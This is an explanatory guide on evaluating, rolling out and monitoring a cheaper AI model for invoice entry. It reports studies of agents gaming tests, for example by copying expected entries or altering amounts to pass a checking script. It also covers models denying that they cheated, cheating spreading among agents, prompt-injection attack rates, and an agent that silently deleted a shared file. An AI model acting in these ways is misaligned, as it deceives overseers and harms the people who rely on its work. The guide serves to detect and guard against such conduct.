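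*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's fast Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The figures are imprecise (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the largest differences are far too big to be due to chance. Model size does not explain all the differences, since Claude Opus 5, a large model, cheated in 14.1% of runs. Still, a company that replaces a leading model with a fast or open-weight one could end up with many times as much cheating.

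A model that exploits a flaw in the test can pass the gate because the gate counts only what its checks record. Suppose the cheaper model does the work properly on 90% of invoices and gets another 6% past the checks by finding the folder of expected entries. It scores 96%, slightly better than a strong model that enters 95% correctly without using the folder. The folder doesn't exist in daily use, so the cheaper model falls to 90%. The company has accepted a model 5 points worse than the strong one, which the gate would almost certainly have rejected if the folder had been out of reach.

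NIST, the US standards institute, calls this solution contamination and found cases in which agents had passed established tests this way.

Other shortcuts do more harm after the test than during it. A model might misread the tax on an invoice and then, when check_total.py reports that the amounts don't add up, change the net amount until they do. The eval would catch this by comparing the entry with the expected one. In daily work there is no expected entry, and the false figures look verified because they pass the script's check.

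It is hard to detect cheating by asking the model about it or by having another model read the traces. When the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute used a model to search the traces for rule-breaking actions, and it treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the search may miss some cases.

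Efroni's method deliberately puts a shortcut in the task so that a program can detect whether the model took it. The wholesaler could add a file of "expected entries" to the harness and put a harmless false digit in each of the file's invoice numbers. Any entry that repeats a false digit came from the file. The real answers should be kept where the model cannot reach them.

The wording of the task may also affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". A developer should therefore remove shortcuts from any example traces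 in the skill. Describing a shortcut to forbid it might also backfire, though Vaid tested shared records of teammates' work, not skills.

### The system in use

A pass is evidence only about the system the company tested, including the model, harness, settings and safeguards. Anthropic measured how often planted instructions could take over its browser agent. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that with Claude Opus 4.8, these attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% with them. A customer who tested one setup and used the other would misjudge the attack success rate by a factor of about 60.

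After a pass, a developer may lower the model's reasoning effort to save money. In Kelly and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 91.7% of questions correctly on single runs at its highest setting and 79.3% at its lowest tested setting, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about 97% at both. The developer can't know whether a cheaper setting will reduce accuracy without running the test again.

A request that names one model may run on another. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so Kelly and colleagues had to leave the older model out of their main results. The wholesaler should record the exact model version, reasoning setting, skill, scripts and escalation rule used in the test, and compare that record with the live system on the first day. It can also send 50 of the test invoices through the live system and investigate any entries that differ.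 After that, it should monitor the live system for later changes.

### Behaviour that the eval never asked about

The wholesaler's test covers invoices with changed bank accounts. It may have no case where the second page is missing, the supplier list won't open, or the invoice contains an instruction addressed to the software. Comparisons of larger and smaller models suggest that it is unsafe to assume, as people tend to, that the cheaper model will handle such cases sensibly because the strong one always has. The smaller model is not always worse, however.

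Kelly and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about whether models admit that information is missing. Some of their reasoning and language questions are about things that never happened or don't exist. Under the 16-run standard, Fable 5.2 scored 83.3% on the reasoning and language part of the test, and Haiku 5.5 scored 37.8%. But that part has only 18 groups of questions, and most of them test something else.

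The same study shows that the choice of vendor may matter. A model judge found expressions of doubt in 39% of the wrong answers it examined from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge found fewer, but in the same order. Kelly and colleagues did not label correct answers, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the doubt was a useful warning. Overall, the models refused to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong runs. A wholesaler whose bookkeepers have learned to look for "I could not read this clearly" should check that a replacement model writes it when it can't read something clearly.

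The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models resist hidden instructions better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to mislead 13 models. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against the small Haiku 4.5, but a model's family mattered more than its capability. *INFUSE* (2026) found nearly the reverse order among OpenAI's models, with attacks compromising GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. A weaker model may sometimes be safer because it is less able to carry out the planted instruction.

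A good result on one kind of behaviour is weak evidence of a good result on another. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's leading models in Gray Swan's tests, but Faisal reports that the Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions.

The wholesaler relies most on the model stopping when unsure, because the wholesaler's skill puts doubtful invoices on hold. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have passed the run.

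Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 43% as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions, and rated 3.4% of the incidents as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they don't show how often these problems happen or whether small models cause more of them. But they do suggest that agents doing too much is a common enough problem to deserve test cases.

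Anthropic's assessments of its own models do not consistently favour larger or smaller ones, so a developer has to look at the particular model. In its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, Anthropic found that it took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than its predecessor but was less aligned overall (its conduct matched its developer's intentions less well) than the larger Opus and Mythos models. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, judged the safety of that small model favourably against Anthropic's other models at the time.

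The company can add test cases for any behaviour it can name. Removing a page, covering the invoice number or making the supplier list unavailable takes minutes, and the right answer is always to put the invoice on hold. A model that passed twenty such cases could still have a failure rate of up to 14%, but the cases would expose a model that usually guesses.

The company can guard against behaviour that nobody has thought of by limiting what the model can do. If the model can write draft entries but cannot change the supplier list, send email or release payments, far fewer untested actions can cause harm. This makes it much more plausible that the test covers everything important.

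### Whether the strong model deserves more trust

Defenders of the procedure can reply that nobody has certified the strong model either. Many companies adopted it because of its reputation and a few impressive trials. The cheaper model has at least passed an explicit test on the company's own invoices, and it seems unfair to require only that model to prove itself in every possible situation.

All five of the leading models in the British tests cheated, and the best model in *Humanity's First Exam* fell short of 93% under the 16-run standard. A newer strong model can also be worse than its predecessor at particular things. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's own test of resistance to planted instructions, down from 99.8% for its predecessor. Where the company has tested both models on the same invoices, those results should outweigh the strong model's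 reputation.

The strong model may also have a working record. Suppose the wholesaler has used it for a year on 48,000 invoices, about 480 of them with changed bank accounts, and no payment has gone to a wrong account. That record puts the failure rate for changed accounts below about 0.6%, which is only slightly stronger evidence than the cheaper model's 300 test cases. But the record also covers every torn page, strange layout and misdirected letter that arrived during the year, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the test. If the company adopted the strong model only last month, there is no such record, and the defenders' argument is much stronger.

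The two models also reached the test differently. The developer repaired the skill to address the cheaper model's known failures and chose that model because it did well. On unusual invoices, where the skill gives no guidance, the result depends more on the model's own ability, and the repairs may not help.

The reply therefore justifies using a tested cheaper model without waiting for proof that it is safe in every respect, but not telling the finance director that quality will hold. The fair response to the missing evidence is to run the new cases on both models, which costs little more than running them on one. If the strong model also guesses when a page is missing, the company already had this problem with the strong model.

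### Wording the result

A statement of the result should name the system, the invoices and the comparison. "As good as the strong model" is too strong, since the cheaper model could be up to 3.4 points worse. "No wrong bank accounts" is true of the 300 cases tested, but the result doesn't prove that the next 300 will have none. No test supports a statement such as "The model is safe."

The statement should also include results that make the cheaper model look worse. If it read only 14 of 20 poor scans correctly and the strong model read 17, the person who approves the switch should know, even though 20 scans are too few to settle the difference. The untested behaviours belong there too, because a reader will otherwise assume that somebody checked them. The wholesaler's statement might read:

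The system was the cheaper model with version 7 of the invoice skill, at the model version and reasoning setting in the attached record. It escalated 12% of the random invoices to the strong model.

We ran the system and the strong model once on each of 500 random invoices from November 2026, all received after work on the skill had ended. The system entered 455 correctly and the strong model entered 460. We estimate that the system is 1 percentage point worse on invoices like these, and it is unlikely to be more than 3.4 points worse. Before the test, we had set the limit at 5 points worse.

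The system entered no wrong bank account on 300 invoices where the account had changed. The true failure rate could still be about 1%, so a person must approve every changed account.

KNOWN WEAKNESS
Poor scans: 14 of 20 correct; strong model, 17 of 20.

NOT TESTED
Missing pages, instructions hidden in invoices, repeated
runs of the same invoice, suppliers new since November.

DECISION
The system may write draft ledger entries. It may not
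change supplier records or release payments. This result
does not cover a different model, setting or skill.
```

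## Running the cheaper model after it passes

The wholesaler's gate used invoices that somebody had already collected and checked. In daily work, attachments arrive late, the provider's service slows down and suppliers send unexpected documents. The company therefore moves the work to the cheaper model in stages and keeps the strong model available in case it needs to switch back.

### Moving the work over in stages

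At first both models process every new invoice, but only the strong model's entries go into the ledger. Engineers call this a shadow deployment. Running it for two weeks would cover about 2,000 invoices and add $100 to the bill. A program compares the two sets of entries, and a bookkeeper reads any that differ. The harness has to save the cheaper model's entries in a separate file, or the ledger will receive every invoice twice.

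*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) measured what this stage adds, in a case study of software that controls physical machines. In each run of the experiment, shadow running revealed 8 cases of unstable retrying and about 17 changes in how the software followed its rules, all of which isolated tests had missed. The retry faults appeared only under live timing. An invoice system could have a similar fault if it retries after a timeout and writes the same entry twice.

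Next, the harness gives the cheaper model a small share of the real work, a step engineers call a canary release. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) suggests about 10% of live traffic, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5% to 10%, with 24 to 48 hours of monitoring. Two days at 10% would give the wholesaler only about 40 invoices, which is enough to notice that the import into the ledger has broken but far too few to notice that the error rate has doubled.

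The harness should pick these invoices at random, since a bookkeeper might choose easy ones. The company should also compare both models over the same days. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the inputs may be changing during a canary release. If more credit notes arrive in December, both models may make more errors, and comparing the cheaper model's December results with the strong model's November results would make the cheaper model look worse than it is.

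*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts with stopping criteria fixed beforehand. The wholesaler's plan might be:

| Stage | Share entered by the cheaper model | Length | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | None | 2 weeks | Any wrong bank account, or more than 15% escalated |
| Small share | 10%, at random | 2 weeks, about 200 invoices | Any wrong bank account, or 27 wrong entries |
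| Half | 50%, at random | 2 weeks | Any wrong bank account, or an alarm from the audits |
| Full | 100% | Until something changes | The same |

In the gate's test, the system got 9% of the random invoices wrong, so 18 wrong entries in 200 would be normal. If the error rate were still 9%, 27 or more would occur only about 2% of the time.

Going back to the strong model means restoring everything that worked before. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the whole configuration, including code and data, as the unit to restore. If the wholesaler switched only the model, the strong model would run with a skill since edited for the cheaper one, and nobody has tested that combination. The harness should also record which version of the system wrote each entry, so a bookkeeper can find and recheck the suspect ones.

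### Sampled audits

Once the cheaper model does all the work, the company no longer has a second entry to compare with each invoice. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) describes the general problem that a company approving changes on eval results alone stops collecting the outcomes that would show whether the eval still predicts them. The company can detect whether that relationship changes over time by checking a random sample of what the eval let through.

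Suppose a company enters 1,000 invoices a day and normally gets 5% of them wrong. A bookkeeper who audits 2% of the invoices checks 20 a day and finds one wrong entry on average. If the failure rate doubles to 10%, the average rises to two. But two or more wrong entries turn up on 26% of days even when the failure rate is still 5%, so a single day's audit is very weak evidence of a change. The company therefore has to add up the wrong entries over a longer period and raise an alarm when the total reaches a fixed number.

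| Working days | Invoices audited | Wrong entries expected at 5% / 10% | Alarm at | False alarm at 5% | Alarm at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 / 2 | 4 | 1.6% | 13% |
| 5 | 100 | 5 / 10 | 10 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 10 | 200 | 10 / 20 | 17 | 2.4% | 79% |
| 20 | 400 | 20 / 40 | 30 | 1.9% | 96% |

The company needs about ten working days to have a good chance of noticing the rise in errors. By then it has entered about 500 more wrong invoices than usual, which cost $2,500 to correct at $5 each. Auditing 10% of invoices would collect the same 200 cases in two days, but would take a bookkeeper 100 minutes a day instead of 20.

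Smaller companies have to audit a larger share. The wholesaler enters about 200 invoices a working day, so auditing 2% would give it four cases a day, and collecting 200 would take ten weeks. To get 20 a day, it has to audit 10%, which costs about $0.05 an invoice, a sixth of its saving. Even a 10% audit will almost certainly miss a rare wrong bank account, so the program that compares account numbers has to check every invoice.

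Recalculating the total every morning makes false alarms more common, for the same reason that checking a test's results early does. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method whose error limits hold however often the company checks the total. Model judges grade every output, and people audit a random sample. An output's chance of being audited can depend on the judges' verdicts and on earlier results, so the bookkeeper can spend more time on doubtful invoices without biasing the estimate.

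Audits also miss problems that nobody thought to grade. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system with 4,286 tests, which passed during most of its silent failures. A person who spent half an hour a week looking at the product as a user found more of them than the automated checks did. This evidence comes from one system, but a similar review takes little time. A bookkeeper, for example, could read through one supplier's whole account each week.

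### Escalation and its triggers

An audit finds a wrong entry after the model has written it. Escalation can prevent the error if something in the run shows that the entry is doubtful.

The most dependable trigger for escalation is a failed check, such as amounts that don't add up. The harness can also run the cheaper model two or three times and escalate if the entries differ, or escalate anything unfamiliar, such as the first invoice from a new supplier. None of these triggers will catch a plausible mistake that the model makes every time on a familiar layout.

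Each trigger has a price:

```
cost per invoice = cheaper runs + check
                   + escalated share × strong run

one run        $0.05 + $0.00 + 10% × $0.40  =  $0.09
three runs     $0.15 + $0.00 + 10% × $0.40  =  $0.19
ten runs       $0.50 + $0.00 + 10% × $0.40  =  $0.54
strong model alone                             $0.40
```

The check here is a script, which costs practically nothing. A model judge would add its own cost to every invoice.

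*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested escalating a question to a strong model when a small model's repeated answers disagree. This worked well on school mathematics problems. When a question the small model got wrong was compared with one it got right, its answers disagreed more on the wrong one about 87% of the time. Escalating by disagreement was up to nine points more accurate than escalating the same number of questions at random. But with ten runs per question, the method saves money only if the strong model costs more than 11 times as much per run as the small one when 10% of questions escalate, or 14 times when 30% do. The wholesaler's strong model costs only eight times as much, so the method would not save it money.

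A simple rule may work as well as repeated runs. On artificial arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues found that counting the digits and operations in the question predicted mistakes just as accurately. The wholesaler could start by escalating every handwritten invoice, then check whether repeated runs improve on that rule. Pishehvar and colleagues also dropped a set of questions about obscure facts because the large model usually didn't know the answers either. Similarly, the wholesaler should send any scan that neither model can read straight to a person.

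### Why stated confidence needs testing

The simplest trigger for escalation would be to ask the model how sure it is. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that a model that judges itself accurately should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error). For an ordinary invoice, the threshold is 1 − ($0.40 / $5), or 92%, provided the strong model gets the escalated invoice right. For a $20,000 payment to the wrong account, it is 99.998%. No model can estimate its own accuracy that precisely, so the skill holds every changed account however sure the model is.

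Real models judge their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of the conditions. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close, at 80% against a true 78%, but its estimates under particular conditions were as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

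The models also differed in how cautious they were, and their size did not predict this. Qwen3.5-9B tended to act once it had a 56% chance of being right, while GPT-5-nano tended to escalate below 91%. A company that replaces one cheap model with another could therefore see its escalation rate change sharply even if accuracy stays the same. Instructions help some models, but telling Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating raised its share of right choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. With reasoning switched on as well, it reached 78.8%.

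Asking for a percentage may be no better. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. But stated confidence works in some settings. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models from three companies scored students' work and passed the decisions they were unsure about to a large model. After the researchers tuned the confidence threshold for each model family, this cost 49% to 81% less than always using the large model.

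The wholesaler can use the invoices it set aside for choosing a model to check whether stated confidence is a useful signal. It sorts the entries by confidence and looks at where the errors are. If most errors are in the least confident fifth, the signal is useful even if the percentages are wrong. The wholesaler has to repeat this check for each new model version because an update can change how well confidence matches accuracy, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes.

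Cascades, which pass doubtful cases up a chain of models, became popular with FrugalGPT, a 2023 system. Long chains now look unnecessary. *Is Escalation Worth It?* found that allowing more than two models failed to improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. The third model often fails on the same questions as the second.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a variation in which the cheaper model asks a stronger one for guidance on a difficult decision, then finishes the task itself. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation describes this as a weaker fit for single questions and answers, where there is nothing to plan. Processing an invoice also involves little planning, so handing the whole invoice to the stronger model is probably simpler.

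### Changes that void a pass

The gate's result applies to one system and one kind of mail. Any of these changes can make it out of date:

| Change | Example | How the company can notice |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider sends requests for the old name to a successor | Provider's notices, weekly rerun of fixed invoices |
| Edited skill | A bookkeeper adds a rule for fuel surcharges | Version number on every entry |
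| Changed harness | A new PDF reader drops a column | Log of software updates |
| Different host or numerical precision | A cheaper host stores the weights with fewer digits | Contract, weekly rerun of fixed invoices |
| Shift in inputs | The company starts buying from Poland | Monthly count of suppliers, currencies and document types |

The effects of editing the skill are easy to underestimate. In the experiments in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, well-meant additions to a prompt had mixed effects on strict formatting, use of sources and instruction-following, improving some and worsening others. Similarly, a new rule for fuel surcharges could cause errors in how the model handles credit notes.

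After some edits, the bookkeeper doesn't need to grade 500 invoices again. The company can run the edited system on 500 recent invoices for about $45, including escalation, and have the bookkeeper read only the entries that changed. A new model will change many more entries, so it should go through the full evaluation.

Pinning a dated model name offers some protection, but the name alone can't show that the tested system is still running. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to six OpenAI model names for two months and recorded the code that OpenAI attaches to each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Across 69,600 answers, even the most stable dated name returned 37 different codes, and the most common accounted for only 18.8% of its answers. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes mean, and a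 new code doesn't necessarily mean that the answers have changed.

### When a provider retires the model

Some model changes have a known date, such as when a provider retires a model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched code on GitHub for changes that moved an application off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. An estimated 82% of these migrations came after the provider had shut the model down, typically more than a month later. Not all of these applications had broken. Of the late migrations that people read and classified, 40% were repairs to a working product, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% were tidying up.

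Longer notice seems to help. Developers were late in 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models, which came with 60 to 114 days' notice, but in only 13% of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API, which came with a year's notice. Leaving the Assistants API required developers to rewrite code, which may also have made them plan ahead. Projects that had already been through one retirement were no more punctual the next time, though there were only 85 of them.

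Kim also found that some applications hid the failure. One that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" to everything because its error handling supplied a default answer. An invoice harness with this fault might put every invoice on hold without alerting anyone. The harness should stop and alert somebody instead. In 94% of the migrations, developers had to edit source code, often just to change the model's name. The wholesaler can avoid that edit by keeping the name in one settings file. Only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression test.

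The wholesaler should put the retirement dates of both models in its calendar, since losing the strong model would take away both its fallback and its standard of comparison. Sixty days is short because the three stages before full use take six weeks, which leaves 18 days to choose a successor, repair the skill and run the gate.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration that started with an evaluation. The software company Verint had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering product that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven models had passed its legal, privacy and cost checks. Verint dropped two that could not reliably produce the required XML format, then three that were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one that was too slow. For most work, it chose Alibaba's Qwen3-32B over the higher-scoring Claude 4.5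 Haiku because Qwen3-32B cost less and was available in every region. Qwen3-32B's estimated gain in correct answers over the old model was 9.8 points on Verint's own questions and 6.4 on a public set.

Verint's rule was stricter than the wholesaler's. Amazon's Nova Lite scored slightly above the old model on both sets, and its lower bounds were 4.8 and 1.9 points below the old model, so it would have passed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. Verint lost little by rejecting Nova Lite because it had better candidates.

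The grading is the weak point. People marked 121 answers on these two sets to measure the model judge's errors, and on Verint's own questions the judge passed 37.5% of the wrong answers. The correction for these errors used the same rates for every candidate, so a model whose mistakes were unusually convincing could have gained an advantage. Casey and colleagues also tried to adapt the prompt to one of the finalists, by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new prompts was clearly better than the one written for the old model.

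### Detecting a substituted model

A provider can also change the model, by accident or to save money, without telling anyone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

Their own method looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly divided between two first words for its response. With randomness at its lowest setting, even a tiny change to the model tends to shift its responses to such a prompt toward one of the two words. They repeated a few of these prompts every day on 53 commercial services and found lasting changes in eight of them within 23 days. One of these changes matched a public notice that the host had redirected a Mistral model to a different one. Checking every hour would cost about $0.52 a year per service. The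 method can detect a change, but it can't identify the new model or tell whether it is worse.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a reseller is serving the same model as the developer, by asking for obscure facts at the edge of what the genuine model knows. On such questions, a model often repeats the same answer, right or wrong, while other models give different ones. The method caught all 155 substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 tests of the genuine one. It flagged seven of 28 services from six resellers, and six of those seven claimed to be Claude models. A check costs at most $0.67 once the questions exist. If a reseller sends only some requests to a cheaper model, the method detects this reliably once that share reaches 15% to 34%, depending on the pair of models.

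For an open-weight model, the company can compare the host's answers with those of a genuine copy it runs on its own hardware. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the host once and to the local copy 100 times. If the models are the same, the ranks of the host's answers among the local ones should be evenly spread. The test often detected versions stored at 4 bits per weight, but rarely those stored at 8 bits. It also requires running a local copy, which many customers use a host to avoid.

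A difference in output does not prove fraud because, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, honest providers also change the output through default instructions and randomness settings. For agents, ordinary text may not be available to compare, so *AgentProv* (2026) looks at which tools the model chooses. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) compares a reseller's accuracy with the official service's and does not try to identify the replacement model.

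That last approach is closest to what the wholesaler needs. The wholesaler can send the same 50 invoices through the live system every week for $2.50 and compare the entries with earlier ones. The repeated runs from the week of the gate show how much variation is normal.

### Returning failures to the eval

Every wrong entry that an audit or a supplier's complaint uncovers is a useful test case, but it can't go into the final test set if anyone will use it to repair the skill. The simplest way to keep the repair cases separate is to assign each supplier's audited invoices to a set before anyone grades them. Invoices from half the suppliers go into the sets used to write the skill and choose a model, and the rest go into a sealed set for the final test. The bookkeeper still corrects the sealed set's wrong entries in the ledger, but nobody shows them to the strong model or to the person who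 edits the skill.

With 20 audits a day, the wholesaler would seal about ten invoices a day and have 500 for a new final test in ten weeks. If its model were then retired at short notice, it would already have the invoices it needs to test a replacement.

A wrong bank account in the sealed set is serious enough that the company should investigate it at once and move the case to the writing set. It should then replace the case with a different invoice of the same difficulty, because removing only the failures would make the sealed set steadily easier. Supplier complaints should also go into the writing set, but they should never count toward the error rate, because suppliers complain about underpayments far more often than about overpayments.

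The expected answers also go out of date. When a tax rate or an expense code changes, somebody has to update the skill and every test entry that depends on it, or the eval will fail models that follow the new rule. AWS's *AGENTCOST02-BP04 Implement model customization for long-term cost reduction*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business on fine-tuned models, recommends refreshing them every quarter with examples from production logs. The examples come from runs that finished without a software error, and people review a sample. This selection method would be too loose for the wholesaler's eval, because an entry with the wrong expense code also finishes without an error.

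## Results from published substitutions

The wholesaler's figures are invented, so they can't show how often a cheaper model succeeds. Several companies and developers have published real attempts, but none followed the whole procedure. Many trained the cheaper model instead of giving it a skill. In their accounts, Airbnb, Backbase, Revolut, Salesforce and Spiral Scout don't mention setting a margin before the test.

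### Small models trained for one job

The largest test comes from the holiday rental company Airbnb. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha compared models for detecting content that breaks the company's rules on pricing and payment. Thousands of requests arrive each minute, and the model must return a result within 200 milliseconds because the result determines whether the content appears. The test used 10,000 weighted examples that were not in the training data.

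The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the rules) with recall (the share of violations flagged). A perfect score is 1. Gemma4-E2B, an open-weight model with 2 billion effective parameters, scored 0.563 before further training. After training on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's examples, it scored 0.902 and typically answered in 35 milliseconds. GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, which gives an F1 of 0.88, and typically took about 900 milliseconds.

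Gibson and Elmalaha also tried improving the instructions by replacing the usual prompt of about 400 words with one of 2,700 words that described each kind of violation, with worked examples and common false alarms. The leading commercial models gained one to three points and roughly matched the trained model. Models fast enough for the job improved only modestly and stayed far behind. However, every model received the same long prompt, and revising the instructions to correct one small model's particular mistakes might have achieved more.

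The scoring slightly favoured models that return a probability, because Gibson and Elmalaha reported the best F1 that any cut-off gave these models on the test set. Most commercial models gave only a yes or no. With 10,000 examples the advantage is probably small, and plain accuracy ranked the models in nearly the same order. Gibson and Elmalaha compared candidates on stored examples and do not report what happened to live results when one model replaced another.

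At Airbnb's volume, the frontier models cost about 100 times as much as the single rented GPU that runs the small model, not counting the work of collecting the training examples. Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, the commercial models were cheaper, because a GPU costs the same when it is idle. Even 15 requests a minute is about 650,000 a month, and the wholesaler has 4,000 invoices a month, so it should pay by the token.

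Salesforce similarly replaced one part of a larger system. According to the company's *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models*, its customer service agents once ran entirely on one rented frontier model. A trained version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, now identifies the topic of each request in about 26 milliseconds, compared with 1,446 for a general frontier model. Accuracy on safety topics rose from 95% to 99%, and conversations drifted off topic about 10% of the time, down from 20%.

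Salesforce does not say how many requests it tested. A rise from 95 to 99 percent could easily be luck on 100 requests, but not on 10,000. Salesforce also does not say how much money it saved, and it still uses a frontier model for multi-step reasoning.

The banking software company Backbase trained a model to answer bank customers' questions from the bank's own documents. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) compares it with GPT-4.1 and with Gemma 3 12B, the open-weight model Backbase started from. The test had 258 questions from three financial institutions, with reference answers written by people. Some questions had no answer in the documents.

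| Model | Answer quality (1–10) | Citation quality (0–100) | F1 | Said "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 5.70 | 80.2 | 0.964 | 4.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.72 | 70.8 | 0.900 | 20.2% |
| FinRAG-12B | 6.21 | 73.1 | 0.936 | 12.0% |

Model judges supplied the two quality scores. GPT-4.1 judged the citations, including its own, so a preference for its own answers can't explain why it came last. But FinRAG-12B beat its untrained starting point on only one of the three scores. Katerenchuk and colleagues argue that the untrained model cites passages whether or not they are relevant and too rarely refuses questions it can't answer. FinRAG-12B's refusals need checking too, because in a comparison of training methods, the version trained in two stages, like the final model, refused 13.2% of the questions, and only 56% of those refusals were correct.

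At 10,000 questions a day, FinRAG-12B costs about $0.001 per question, compared with $0.02 to $0.05 for GPT-4.1, and answers three to five times as fast as GPT-4.1. Computing for training cost $1,800, which a company with that volume would recover in four to ten days. The $1,800 excludes the staff time spent preparing 98,648 training examples.

Noeri, a company that specialises open-weight models for its customers, reports larger gains in *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026). Its specialised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 66.0% on a finance and law benchmark at $0.13 a task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 55.4%, at $0.52 a task. The standard errors are about one point, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. But Noeri's process adjusts the harness as well as the model, and Opus 5.5 might also gain from a harness built for the task.

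### Changing the instructions instead of the model

*We Made a Client's AI Worse On Purpose*, from Spiral Scout, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, describes something much closer to fitting a skill. An unnamed client's shopping assistant passed all eight test scenarios on Claude Sonnet but only one on the smaller Haiku. After four weeks of repairs, it passed all eight again at about a tenth of the token cost.

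One tool had failed about 10% of the time on Sonnet and 80% on Haiku. Its description was poor, and Sonnet had been inferring the intended meaning. With a clearer description and stricter arguments, the tool worked about 95% of the time on Haiku. Repairing the tools raised the score from one scenario to four. The rest of the gain came from rewriting a 14,000-character prompt that had grown through months or years of patches. The repaired assistant also worked better than the original when the client moved it back to Sonnet.

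The fall from eight to one is too large to attribute to chance. The recovery is weaker evidence because the team repaired the assistant until it passed those scenarios. Even on eight new scenarios, a perfect score would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%.

In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) also adapted the instructions to each model, using a banking benchmark. One configuration sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar reports success on held-out tasks at three budgets, which avoids the main weakness of Spiral Scout's test. The costs cover whole runs but exclude developer time.

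That exclusion could change the decision for a small company. Repairs took Spiral Scout's client four weeks. If they took the wholesaler the same time, with one developer paid $50 an hour, they would cost $8,000. At a saving of $0.30 an invoice, the wholesaler would have to process about 27,000 invoices to recover that, which would take nearly seven months. Nambiar's method also depends on being able to tell successful runs from failed ones. Benchmarks include a way to do this, but the wholesaler has to pay a bookkeeper to check the results.

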